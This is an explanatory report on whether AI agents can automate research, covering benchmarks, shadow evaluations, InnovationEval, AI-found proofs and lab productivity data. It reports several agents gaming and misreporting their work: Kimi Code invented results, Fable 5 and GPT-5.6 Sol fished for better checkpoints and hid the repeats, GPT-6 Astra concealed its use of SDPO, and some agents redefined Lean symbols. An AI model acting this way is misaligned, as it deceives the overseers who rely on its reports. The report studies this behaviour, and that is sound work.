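Acceptance doesn't show that the results are right, either. NeurIPS tells its reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments, not to verify every line. SAI, a group co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, tried to rerun the 168 papers that the ICML conference had picked for talks in 2026, out of 23,918 submissions, and completed 105. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), 34 of these reruns reproduced more than 40% of the paper's claims, and only 8 reproduced more than 80%. Many reruns failed because of missing files, broken software or a public model that had gone offline, so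 the other 97 papers aren't necessarily wrong. The typical rerun cost about $8,900, which no conference could afford for every submission.

### Automated reviewers

A language model can review a paper for far less money than human reviewers can. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes a reviewer built on OpenAI's o4-mini that writes five separate reviews and combines them. Its balanced accuracy on past ICLR decisions was 69%, compared with 66% for human reviewers in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer would also accept and the share of rejected papers that it would also reject, so guessing scores 50%. The automated reviewer therefore predicts a human committee's decisions about as well as another human committee does, which the NeurIPS experiments show to be a low standard.

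Assuming that accuracy holds for papers by AI agents is also risky, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, using a test called ResearchArena. They gave three coding agents 13 topics in computer science, such as operating-system design and computer vision. Each agent wrote three papers per topic, choosing its own questions and running its own experiments. The 117 papers cost about $9 each. Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 4.6, Codex on GPT-5.4 and Kimi Code on Kimi K2.5.

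The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated tool that reads only the manuscript, scored each paper out of 10. All three agents then reviewed every paper with access to its code and logs. Two of the researchers also checked each paper by hand, and the last three columns of the table come from these checks.

| Agent | Score, manuscript only | Score, with code and logs | Paper doesn't match code or results | False references | Too few experiments |
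|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

Judged on the manuscripts alone, Claude Code's papers scored slightly above the average human submission to ICLR 2025, which scored 5.42. But the automated reviewer's scores barely separated accepted human papers from rejected ones. It gave an average of 5.59 to papers that ICLR had accepted and 5.34 to those it had rejected, a gap of 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 for human reviewers on the same papers. Zhang and colleagues also read the automated reviews and classified each as an acceptance or a rejection. By that classification, the automated reviewer accepted 76% of the papers that ICLR accepted and 52% of those it rejected, a balanced accuracy of 62%.

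Claude Code's lead over Codex nearly disappeared when the evaluation included the code and logs. Codex wrote modest but mostly honest papers. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, about 13 per paper, but spent the least time on the work, about four hours, and often invented results for experiments it had not completed.

The researchers concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference. However, they knew that agents had written the papers, and they didn't put any human papers through the review that included code and logs. SAI's reruns suggest that many human papers would also have lost points in that review. A lack of computing power doesn't seem to explain why the agents ran too few experiments. When Codex used much more powerful hardware to repeat the eight topics that needed GPUs, its average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26.

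Automated checking has improved since then. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured the share of errors that language models can find in papers evaluating public policies. In early 2025 the best models found about 30%. By February 2026 they found five out of six, and in July GPT-5.6 Sol found 99% in a set where each paper had one error. A reviewer this thorough might catch most of the invented numbers in ResearchArena. But a model that finds 99% of errors could also raise many false alarms, and a paper without errors can still address an unimportant question.

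### Ideas before and after the experiment

A research proposal gives a reviewer even less to check than a manuscript does. In 2024, Si, Yang and Hashimoto published a study of language models' research ideas that involved more than 100 researchers in language processing. Zhang and colleagues, who used the study's lessons in the instructions for their own agents, say the main lesson is that the models' ideas tend to be new but hard to carry out. The ideas are often vague about how the method would work, and they leave out the existing methods it should be compared with.

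Si and colleagues followed this up in 2025 by having researchers carry out ideas from both sources. The language model's ideas had been rated well as proposals, but their ratings fell more than those of the human ideas once reviewers saw the experiments' results. The models in both studies are now old, but proposals are still hard to judge because the faults in a vague plan don't show until someone tries to follow it.

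### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis, Kapoor and their colleagues designed a test, which they call a shadow evaluation, to avoid most of these problems. They found researchers who had submitted a paper to NeurIPS 2026 but had not yet made it public, and gave an agent the paper's central question. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as if they were reviewing it for the conference. The agent can't have memorised the answer or found it online, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

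They ran the agent on two papers. Personas is about whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits that researchers can measure, and adjust by changing the model's weights. TabPFN is about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. These models lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from the old. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but not when the data change harmlessly.

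Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. It had six days, $3,000 of model use, a separate budget for graphics chips, and the open web. The graders rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| Grader's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

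The TabPFN agent tried several warning signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent also proposed an alarm that uses only the model's predictions. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect alarm scores 1, it scored 0.76 on artificially altered data but 0.60 on real changes. David Africa, who graded the Personas paper, called its experiments "bizarre" and said its traits appeared hand-picked.

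Both graders were impressed by other parts of the work. The agents reviewed the literature well, used hundreds of hours of chip time and repaired nearly every technical fault without help. When four rented machines kept crashing, for example, the TabPFN agent traced the fault to a missing system folder. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues had asked their collaborators to predict what would happen, and nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas, but the agents did badly once those hypotheses ran into trouble.

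### How the two projects went wrong

The researchers found five recurring failures in the agents' logs. The most damaging was poor judgement about how much evidence a good paper needs. Both agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small sets of examples that they had chosen or made up themselves, and dropped the ideas when the results were weak. Because they always started with the boldest idea, they were left with the least interesting one.

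The agents also responded to criticism without creativity. Each could send its draft to a second copy of the model, which was given only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form. In about fifteen rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised most of the problems that human graders later raised. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. An outside tool rated early drafts more favorably, and both agents gave its reviews too much weight. This was the same Stanford reviewer that could hardly separate good papers from bad in ResearchArena.

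Neither agent started over. The TabPFN agent ruled out six approaches within fourteen hours, then wrote a paper about the failure instead of trying a seventh, though it had more than 100 hours left. Kirgis and colleagues admit that they required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had nothing worth writing up. *FARBench* (2026), an anonymous paper still under review, reports similar behaviour on different tasks in its benchmark of the same name. In about 30% of episodes, the agent responded to a poor result by editing the same part of its solution again, such as the data processing, when it should have rethought that part entirely.

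The agents also managed their resources badly. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent, and one said it was finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models underestimate how much an agent can do in an hour because they were trained on accounts of work by people, who are much slower.

Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. They were supposed to explore for 48 hours unless a second agent judged that less was enough. The Personas agent planned 42 hours but stopped after five. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

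Seven of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would cherry-pick their results, but the logs contained no significant reward hacking. The agents gave up attractive claims when their own tests contradicted them. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught all five.

### Objections and the rerun

Two papers are too few to establish a success rate. The collaborators' median forecast was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If that forecast were right, agents would fail on both papers 49% of the time. The two rejections are therefore only weak evidence against the forecast, and most of the evidence comes from the logs. The researchers saw the same weaknesses in five runs, including two earlier trials with the model's reasoning turned off.

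The graders, who are also co-authors of the evaluation, knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were plainly poor and that they have released the reviews and most of the other records so that others can judge. They also disclose that some of the team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. A stronger design would mix the agents' papers with the originals and send both to outside reviewers who didn't know which was which.

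Another possibility is that OpenClaw limited the model's performance. A software fault crashed the agent's session 14 times in the TabPFN run and 5 times in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. The researchers point out that the run with more crashes failed in the same ways as the other. They also had Claude Fable 5 try to improve the harness after the early trials, but the model made sweeping changes based on single examples and fixed none of the basic problems.

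They then repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, with the same time and money. This agent found a real dataset that had shifted over time, while the Claude agent had mostly worked without one. But its experiments were again too small, it contributed nothing new, and it reported a negative result. It also spent all $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. The rerun makes it unlikely that a fault in OpenClaw caused the TabPFN failure, but nobody repeated the Personas project.

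The objection about time is harder to answer, because the original authors had months and the agents had six days. Kirgis and colleagues argue that more time would have produced a longer paper with the same faults, since the agents didn't use the time they had. That is plausible, but the study gave no human researcher the same six days, and most people would struggle to write a NeurIPS paper in a week. The study shows that agents can't yet take over a project of this kind, but not how far they are behind a person working under the same limits.

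### InnovationEval

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes early results from Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which uses a numerical measure instead of graders' opinions. The test asks an agent to invent a new method for post-training a language model. Epoch then compares the gain with the gain from a method that human researchers had recently published and the model had never seen. Garikaparthi and colleagues also hid a published method from their agents in ResearchGym, but gave them at most 24 hours. Epoch gave each model 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

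The hidden method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO. Language models often learn programming and mathematics by trial and error. The model attempts a problem, a checker marks the answer right or wrong, and training makes successful answers more likely. A single mark for a long answer doesn't show which step was wrong, but the checker often also produces useful text, such as an error message. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduces SDPO to use that text. The model processes its attempt again together with the feedback, and training pushes the original model towards what it would have written with that feedback. SDPO provides a training signal for every word of the answer and doesn't need a stronger model as a teacher.

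Neither model came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the baseline, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods at similar training times and counted only the gains that fell within the task, Sol's share dropped to 15%, and even that seems to have come from older methods that Sol could see. Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

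Both models had reported better results than this. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which can make a useless method appear to work. The models' written reasoning shows that both understood this. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its report mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's report left them out.

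The reports also described the new mechanisms in detail without making clear that they had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work that the models had drawn on. Although few of the statements were false, a reader would have believed that each model had invented something useful. Epoch's staff had to check every result to find out otherwise. If a lab has to do the same, agents save it less time than their output suggests.

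This record is worse than in the shadow evaluations, where the agents reported their failures openly. The task may explain the difference, because a negative result is acceptable in a NeurIPS paper but counts as a failure when a model is told to beat a baseline. Evaluators can remove the incentive to hide failures by scoring the average of several fresh runs, as Prime Intellect did in its speedrun.

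On that fixed target, Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting recipe and the human record, while GPT-5.6 Sol closed 35.9%, according to Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. Both models did far worse at inventing a method, and Sol did better than Fable 5. That test had only one hidden method, so the reversal may be due to chance. Fable 5 may also have been held back because Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, which is why Kirgis and colleagues couldn't use it in their main runs.

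### When the models knew the answer

Newer models came out while Epoch was finishing its report. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, so testing them could no longer reveal whether they could invent the method, only whether they could make it work.

GPT-6 Astra scored highest of all the models, using a method based on part of SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO when describing its work, though it had searched for the name in the code it was given. Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memory. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. It then presented another change as its main discovery, although that change had contributed little to its score. None of these attempts matched the published result, and neither did Fable 5 in a separate test where Epoch gave it the text of the paper.

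So a shortage of ideas can't be the only obstacle. Fable 5.1 had the right idea but dropped it when early results were poor, much as the agents in the shadow evaluations had dropped their best hypotheses. GPT-6 Astra's trouble with SDPO is also consistent with its results on PaperBenchX, where it fully reproduced only 13 of 93 papers.

SDPO is a demanding comparison because Epoch chose a method that had succeeded, and most human attempts to improve on a strong baseline never become papers. If ten human teams each had 3,000 chip-hours and the same starting code, perhaps one would match SDPO, or none. The 15% result shows that the models fell well short of a good published discovery, but without knowing how many human teams would match SDPO, we can't tell how the models compare with ordinary researchers. Owen and Bye stress how fast the models are improving and plan to repeat the test with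 other methods.

### Choosing the question

In both the shadow evaluations and InnovationEval, people chose the question. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, tested whether models can choose one themselves in American politics, a field with no benchmark score to aim at. They asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, to propose a study with an important causal question and a convincing way to answer it. Each model did this 15 times, after reading summaries of 22 papers by the political economist James Snyder.

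Graders then compared pairs of proposals, one written by a model and one condensed from a highly cited paper by Snyder, without being told which was which. The graders were language models and PhD candidates in American politics. They judged which study would answer its own question more convincingly and which would teach people more about something important.

Models improved suddenly at designing studies. Graders preferred GPT-4's design to Snyder's only 9% of the time, and almost every model released before 2026 lost more often than it won. Nearly all the leading models released since January 2026 have won more often than they lost. Earlier models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, although the two groups usually differ in many other ways. Newer models look for natural experiments, in which something close to chance decides who is affected. A very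 close election is a typical example, because places where a party barely won resemble those where it barely lost.

The comparison on design somewhat favours the models. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and political scientists have since learned a good deal about such methods. The graders also saw only proposals, and Si and colleagues found that judging a language model's ideas this way makes them look better than they are. For example, a proposal may describe a clever natural experiment that is useless because the records it needs don't exist.

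The models did much worse at choosing questions. Graders found most of their questions clearly less valuable than Snyder's. This comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because it sets their ordinary proposals against some of a leading scholar's most cited papers.

Hall and Myers suggest the difficulty is more basic, because the human graders didn't consistently agree on which questions were better. If people in the field can't agree, it is unclear what a model should aim for or what a higher score would mean. The value of a question may even depend partly on a person having asked it. But disagreement can't be the whole explanation. Graders choosing at random would have picked the models' questions about half the time, so a clear preference for Snyder's means they shared some standard, even if a loose one.

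Hall and Myers also report a more optimistic finding, about AI research itself, from a group called P-Zero. By the group's own measure, models' "experimental research taste" has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. Both results may be right. Choosing the next experiment to train a better model is a narrower problem than deciding what is worth knowing about politics, and the experiment's outcome soon shows whether the choice was good.

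### FrontierML and the newest models

FrontierML, a benchmark that the start-up Synthetic Sciences released in November 2026, tests an ability between those two. People set the research problem, but the agent has to work out how to measure its own progress. One of the 25 problems is how to train a language model without backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how to change each of a model's weights. The agent has 12 hours, powerful chips, and collections of papers and data. It never sees the final evaluation criteria, so it can't improve its score on them one edit at a time, as an autoresearch agent does.

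None of the five models tested reached the benchmark's high-performance level on any of the 25 problems, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML*. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average, 0.523, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The average is hard to interpret without knowing what a skilled person would score in 12 hours. Synthetic Sciences has released 15 of the problems with full records of the agents' work, which will let other researchers measure how well people do on them, but future models may also train on them.

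The latest evidence on GPT-6.2 Astra comes from ordinary work rather than invention. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff had needed to do. None of the six met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the two highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which combines results from many benchmarks.

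## What proofs and laboratory experiments show about AI research

AI-found proofs of open conjectures are some of the best evidence that models can do real research. An agent can't have memorised a proof that nobody had found, and it can't have tuned the proof to a validation set, because a proof is either valid or not. Mathematicians can now have a computer check every step.

A proof is evidence of real capability only if the answer was previously unknown. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to a TechCrunch story reposted by AIChief, GPT-5 had found solutions that were already in the literature. Seven months later, an OpenAI model that was being tested on a collection of Erdős problems disproved one of his conjectures, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be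 exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a paper explaining it.

### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. A person or an AI model states a theorem in Lean and breaks its proof into steps basic enough for a computer to check against fixed rules. If any step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof.

Publishing only successes inflates benchmark scores, but the proofs that Lean accepts are valid even if a company tried thousands of problems and left out its failures.

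But Lean checks only that the proof establishes the theorem as written in code. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that people still have to check that the code states the theorem they care about. The DeepMind agents that redefined symbols to make a statement trivially true were exploiting this gap. Checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a result whose proof takes up a 199-page paper but whose statement in Lean is nine lines long. Those lines use the standard definitions from Lean's shared library, which leaves little room for tricks.

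A paper can also claim more than its Lean proof covers. In December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure, so one exception would disprove it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one exception, while the papers also claim infinitely many.

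Until recently, translating a proof into Lean took experts so long that they rarely did it. AI has changed this, although early attempts were unreliable. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a Meta project that claimed in May 2026 to have translated 26 textbooks was full of errors. In September Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts accepted the result. Published human proofs have errors too. The start-up Axiom Math found 96 errors, all minor, in 47 papers while translating the classification of finite simple groups.

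### The local smoothing conjecture

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991. The conjecture concerns waves that focus, such as a circular ripple that travels inwards, piles up at the centre and spreads out again. Sogge conjectured that extreme focusing is always brief, so a wave is usually much less concentrated than at its peak.

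Mathematicians express this as a loss of smoothness, counted in derivatives (roughly, how many times one can differentiate the wave). They measure the wave's size by averaging its *p*-th power. In *d* dimensions, the wave can lose (*d* − 1)(1/2 − 1/*p*) derivatives at the worst moment when *p* is at least 2. The conjecture is that averaging over time recovers almost 1/*p* of a derivative when *p* is at least 2*d*/(*d* − 1). In two dimensions with *p* = 4, the loss at the worst moment is a quarter of a derivative, and averaging recovers nearly all of it.

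Mathematicians had already proved some cases, according to DoNews, a Chinese technology site. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang settled the two-dimensional case of the local smoothing conjecture in 2019, and Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the three-dimensional case of the related Kakeya conjecture in 2025. The Kakeya conjecture says that a set containing a needle pointing in every direction must have the full dimension of the space around it, even though it can have zero volume. Local smoothing implies both the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, another central problem in the field, so OpenAI's proof settled all three in every dimension.

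The proof relies on a new auxiliary equation. Zhang Jing (2026) reports in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* that the model produced the proof on 18 October and that a Lean version was ready the next day. OpenAI then published both on the advice of outside experts.

People had supplied the conjecture, earlier results on special cases, and the theory that links the conjecture to the other two problems. The model found the key idea, and people now have to make sense of the proof. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls such manuscripts "raw research data" and says it has asked experts to organise groups to study them. Terence Tao had expected a different division of labour. A June 2026 article quoted by Willison (2026) describes his vision of large collaborations in which people do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work.

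OpenAI also announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. Hundreds of papers rely on the hypothesis. Two of the people who proposed it, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, are leading a review with Ryan Williams of MIT. They say their involvement doesn't certify the result. The disproof reopens the question of how fast these problems can be solved, but researchers still have to find practical algorithms.

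Proofs can take time to check. Zhang Jing reports that on 9 September OpenAI's model proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists as a rigorous theory. The formal check took until 16 October. The company has withheld the proof on the advice of a group led by the physicist David Gross.

In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen describes an AI proof about games in which two players share entangled quantum particles but can't communicate. The problem is how fast the players' chance of winning every game falls as they play more games at once, if they can't always win a single game. In 2016 Yuen proved that it falls at least polynomially, but left open whether it falls exponentially. He says that GPT-5.5 made little progress on this question, but about a month later OpenAI sent over a proof by a newer model. The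 proof starts where Yuen's paper stopped and uses techniques that he thinks specialists in other fields probably already knew. The comparison between the two models wasn't controlled, because OpenAI may have given its model far more time or better instructions. Still, the newer model solved a problem that GPT-5.5 had not, and it couldn't have memorized a published answer because none existed.

### The Riemann hypothesis, class groups and cryptography

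The Riemann hypothesis says that every nontrivial zero of the zeta function has a real part of exactly 1/2. These zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. In early October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that none of them has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof ruled out a quarter of the strip where the zeros could lie. Leech and colleagues describe it as the first result to exclude a strip of fixed width. A proof of the full hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.

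Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about number-theoretic objects called class groups. Radar Digital reported in December 2026 that the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the agents, which ran on an internal version of Gemini 4. A computer checked the main theorems. The result is good evidence of what agents can do with an expert, but it doesn't show how much they could have done without Pagano.

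On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, but said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it affected algorithms in use.

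The agency's confirmation makes this strong evidence of a real discovery. But the secrecy means outsiders can't tell how much the companies' researchers contributed or how many other algorithms the models failed to break.

### Counting the failures

A list of solved problems shows what a model can do, but not how often it succeeds. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI published ten mathematical results found by an early version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. How to interpret that figure depends heavily on whether the model tried ten problems or a thousand.

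OpenAI gave more information on 6 October, when it released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of results. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. The success rate depends on what counts as a success:

| Counted as a success | Number | Share of about 4,000 problems |
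|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A problem that OpenAI says is fully solved | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

The percentages in the last two rows come from Leech and colleagues, who also report that another 27% of the 372 results solve only special cases. Quanta Magazine puts the share with formal proofs at about a third rather than 42%. The two counts may have been made at different times, since OpenAI planned to add more formal proofs after the release.

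The company warned that results without a formal proof could have mistakes. By 10 October it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. Some results depend on others. A 62-page paper shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions, but the paper relies on two other new papers from the same release, and an error in either could invalidate its result.

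The 9.3% rate applies only to this set of problems. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier reported a rate of 45%. The same model could score higher on a set with more easy problems, so the two figures can't show whether the model got better or worse.

The rate also depends on the number of attempts. A paper that came from a single prompt could still be the only success from several runs of that prompt. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, has asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. OpenAI released prompts for only ten of the proofs.

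Failed attempts also raise the cost per result. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. Each result required nearly 11 attempts, so if failures cost as much as successes, the total was about $1,100 to $11,000 per result, which is still cheap for an important theorem.

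Fixing the problems in advance gives a clearer success rate. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians set ten research problems, called First Proof, that they had already solved. OpenAI submitted an attempt at each and judged, after feedback from experts, that at least five were probably correct. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, reviewers found an error in another attempt that the company had been confident about. OpenAI's staff had also sometimes prompted the model to refine its arguments. Still, five successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 81%. The models that proved the October results are also much newer than the one used for First Proof.

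### Hypotheses tested in the laboratory

In biology, researchers have to check a hypothesis with an experiment, which is slower than a proof checker and can give the wrong answer by chance. Gottweis and colleagues (2026) describe Google's AI co-scientist, a system in which several agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. In one project, researchers used it to look for treatments for liver fibrosis, the scarring in a damaged liver. The system suggested three drug targets, each a group of proteins that control gene activity.

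Gary Peltz's laboratory at Stanford University tested drugs against these targets on small clusters of human liver cells, using untreated clusters for comparison. Drugs against two of the three targets reduced the scarring without harming the cells. Peltz had chosen two other targets, and drugs against those didn't work.

The experiment supports the system's hypothesis, but it is weak evidence that the system chooses targets better than Peltz. If two of the five targets would have worked no matter who chose them, both would be among the system's three by chance 30% of the time.

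Ghareeb and colleagues (2026) gave an AI system, Robin, more of the research to do in a search for a drug to treat dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping the cells that support the retina clear away debris, and suggested drugs and a way to test them. People ran the test on cultured human cells, comparing treated cells with untreated ones. Robin analysed the results, found that one drug, a ROCK inhibitor, had helped, and proposed more drugs to try. In the next round, cells clearly removed more debris when treated with ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor that doctors already use for glaucoma.

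The best drug in a batch may have come out on top by luck, just as the best training run may have. Here, a second drug of the same type also worked, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Both projects produced hypotheses that passed a laboratory test, but only in cells. Many drugs that work in cells fail in patients, and it takes years to find out which ones.

### Where checking is expensive

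Mathematics suits AI agents partly because a checker such as Lean can reject bad ideas before anyone spends time on them. If one attempt in 11 succeeds and Lean can identify it, the ten failures use little more than computing time. If an expert needed a week to judge each attempt, each result would take 11 weeks of expert time at the same success rate.

Mathematics also usually gives the agent a precise goal, because whoever states a conjecture has already decided what would count as an answer. In much of science, the researcher still has to make that decision, and a calculation can finish without revealing a mistake. In one PaperBenchX task Huang describes, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had to compare three antenna designs. It completed all three sets of calculations but left a square out of a formula. It also corrected the direction of a connection but did not repeat the full run afterward. It scored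 13.2% on the task, and zero for showing that its results supported the paper's claim.

An early version of GPT-6 Astra found the ten proofs that OpenAI published in August, yet the released model rarely managed a full reproduction on PaperBenchX. This gap between finding proofs and reproducing research could explain why agents that do well in mathematics still struggle with open-ended machine-learning research. Some AI research can be checked with little computation, as AlphaEvolve's faster kernels showed. But a company may have to train a very large model to learn whether a new training method works at that scale.

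## What productivity data from AI companies and field studies show

AI companies have evidence that no benchmark can supply, because their own researchers use agents every day on problems the companies need to solve. OpenAI and Anthropic published some of this evidence in 2026. Most of their figures describe how long agents work, how much they produce or how often they succeed at their assigned tasks, and very few describe how fast the research advances.

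Suppose an agent spends 30 hours writing 5,000 lines of code for a system that filters training data. The hours show only that the agent was running, and the code shows only that it made something, which may not have been needed. A system that does what the researcher asked is better evidence. But the research has advanced only if the filtered data lead to a better model, or if the team learns something useful when they don't.

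### Agent effort at OpenAI

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, its agents ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure adds up the running time of all agents, including helpers that other agents start, and converts it into eight-hour days. An agent running day and night would supply three workdays for each human one, so the average is roughly one such agent per researcher.

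Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of "research output" for each human day. But OpenAI measured effort rather than output. An agent that spends eight hours repeating a failed fix adds a full workday to the total. If it learns to do a job in half the time, it adds less than before.

Agent use also varies widely between researchers. The median researcher used more than $600 of agent computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. A fairly small group may therefore account for much of the 3.1 average. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and the people who build its infrastructure.

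### Code and experiments

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day to the company's codebase as in 2024. The amount had stayed constant from 2021 to 2024. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of that code, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

Anthropic says the eightfold rise in lines of code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Many of its staff, though not all, think Claude's code is now about as good as human code.

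Some of the extra code also does jobs that people would have left undone. Anthropic gives the example of more than 800 fixes Claude made in April 2026, which cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because no one would have made them otherwise.

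Experiments are closer to research than code is, and in August 2026 OpenAI's researchers ran more of them per active experimenter than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. The rise coincided with wider use of Codex, but OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew a lot, which could have allowed the same people to run more experiments without any agents. Researchers may also think less carefully about each experiment when they can run many quickly.

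Smaller but more convincing evidence comes from OpenAI's internal support channels. Researchers now post fewer requests for technical help in one of the main channels, and OpenAI knows of no matching rise in any other human-run channel. One team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. Agents seem to have removed a real source of delay, although OpenAI doesn't estimate how much time this saves.

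### Success on assigned tasks

Anthropic has Claude judge records of its staff's work with Claude Code. A session counts as a success if Claude Code clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer doesn't know what the answer will look like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the problem to an obscure debugging setting in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days.

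A rise of 50 points is hard to explain unless the agent improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the tasks keep changing. If staff learn which jobs Claude does badly and keep those for themselves, the success rate will rise even if the model stays the same. If they give a better model harder jobs, the rate will understate the improvement. The judge may also overlook the kinds of mistakes Claude tends to make. To check the judge, Anthropic could ask engineers to grade a random sample of the same sessions a month later, when they know whether the work held up.

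OpenAI also uses an AI system to judge its agents' work, and it grades the difficulty of tasks by how long a person would need. Among sessions whose outcome the system could determine, success rates generally rose from January to July at several levels of difficulty. OpenAI counts a task as successful even if people had to step in, as they did in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Anthropic doesn't count a session as successful if it needed correction, so the two companies' rates aren't comparable.

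By its own measurements, OpenAI has reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. This definition allows for frequent human intervention, but frequent intervention limits how many agents one person can direct.

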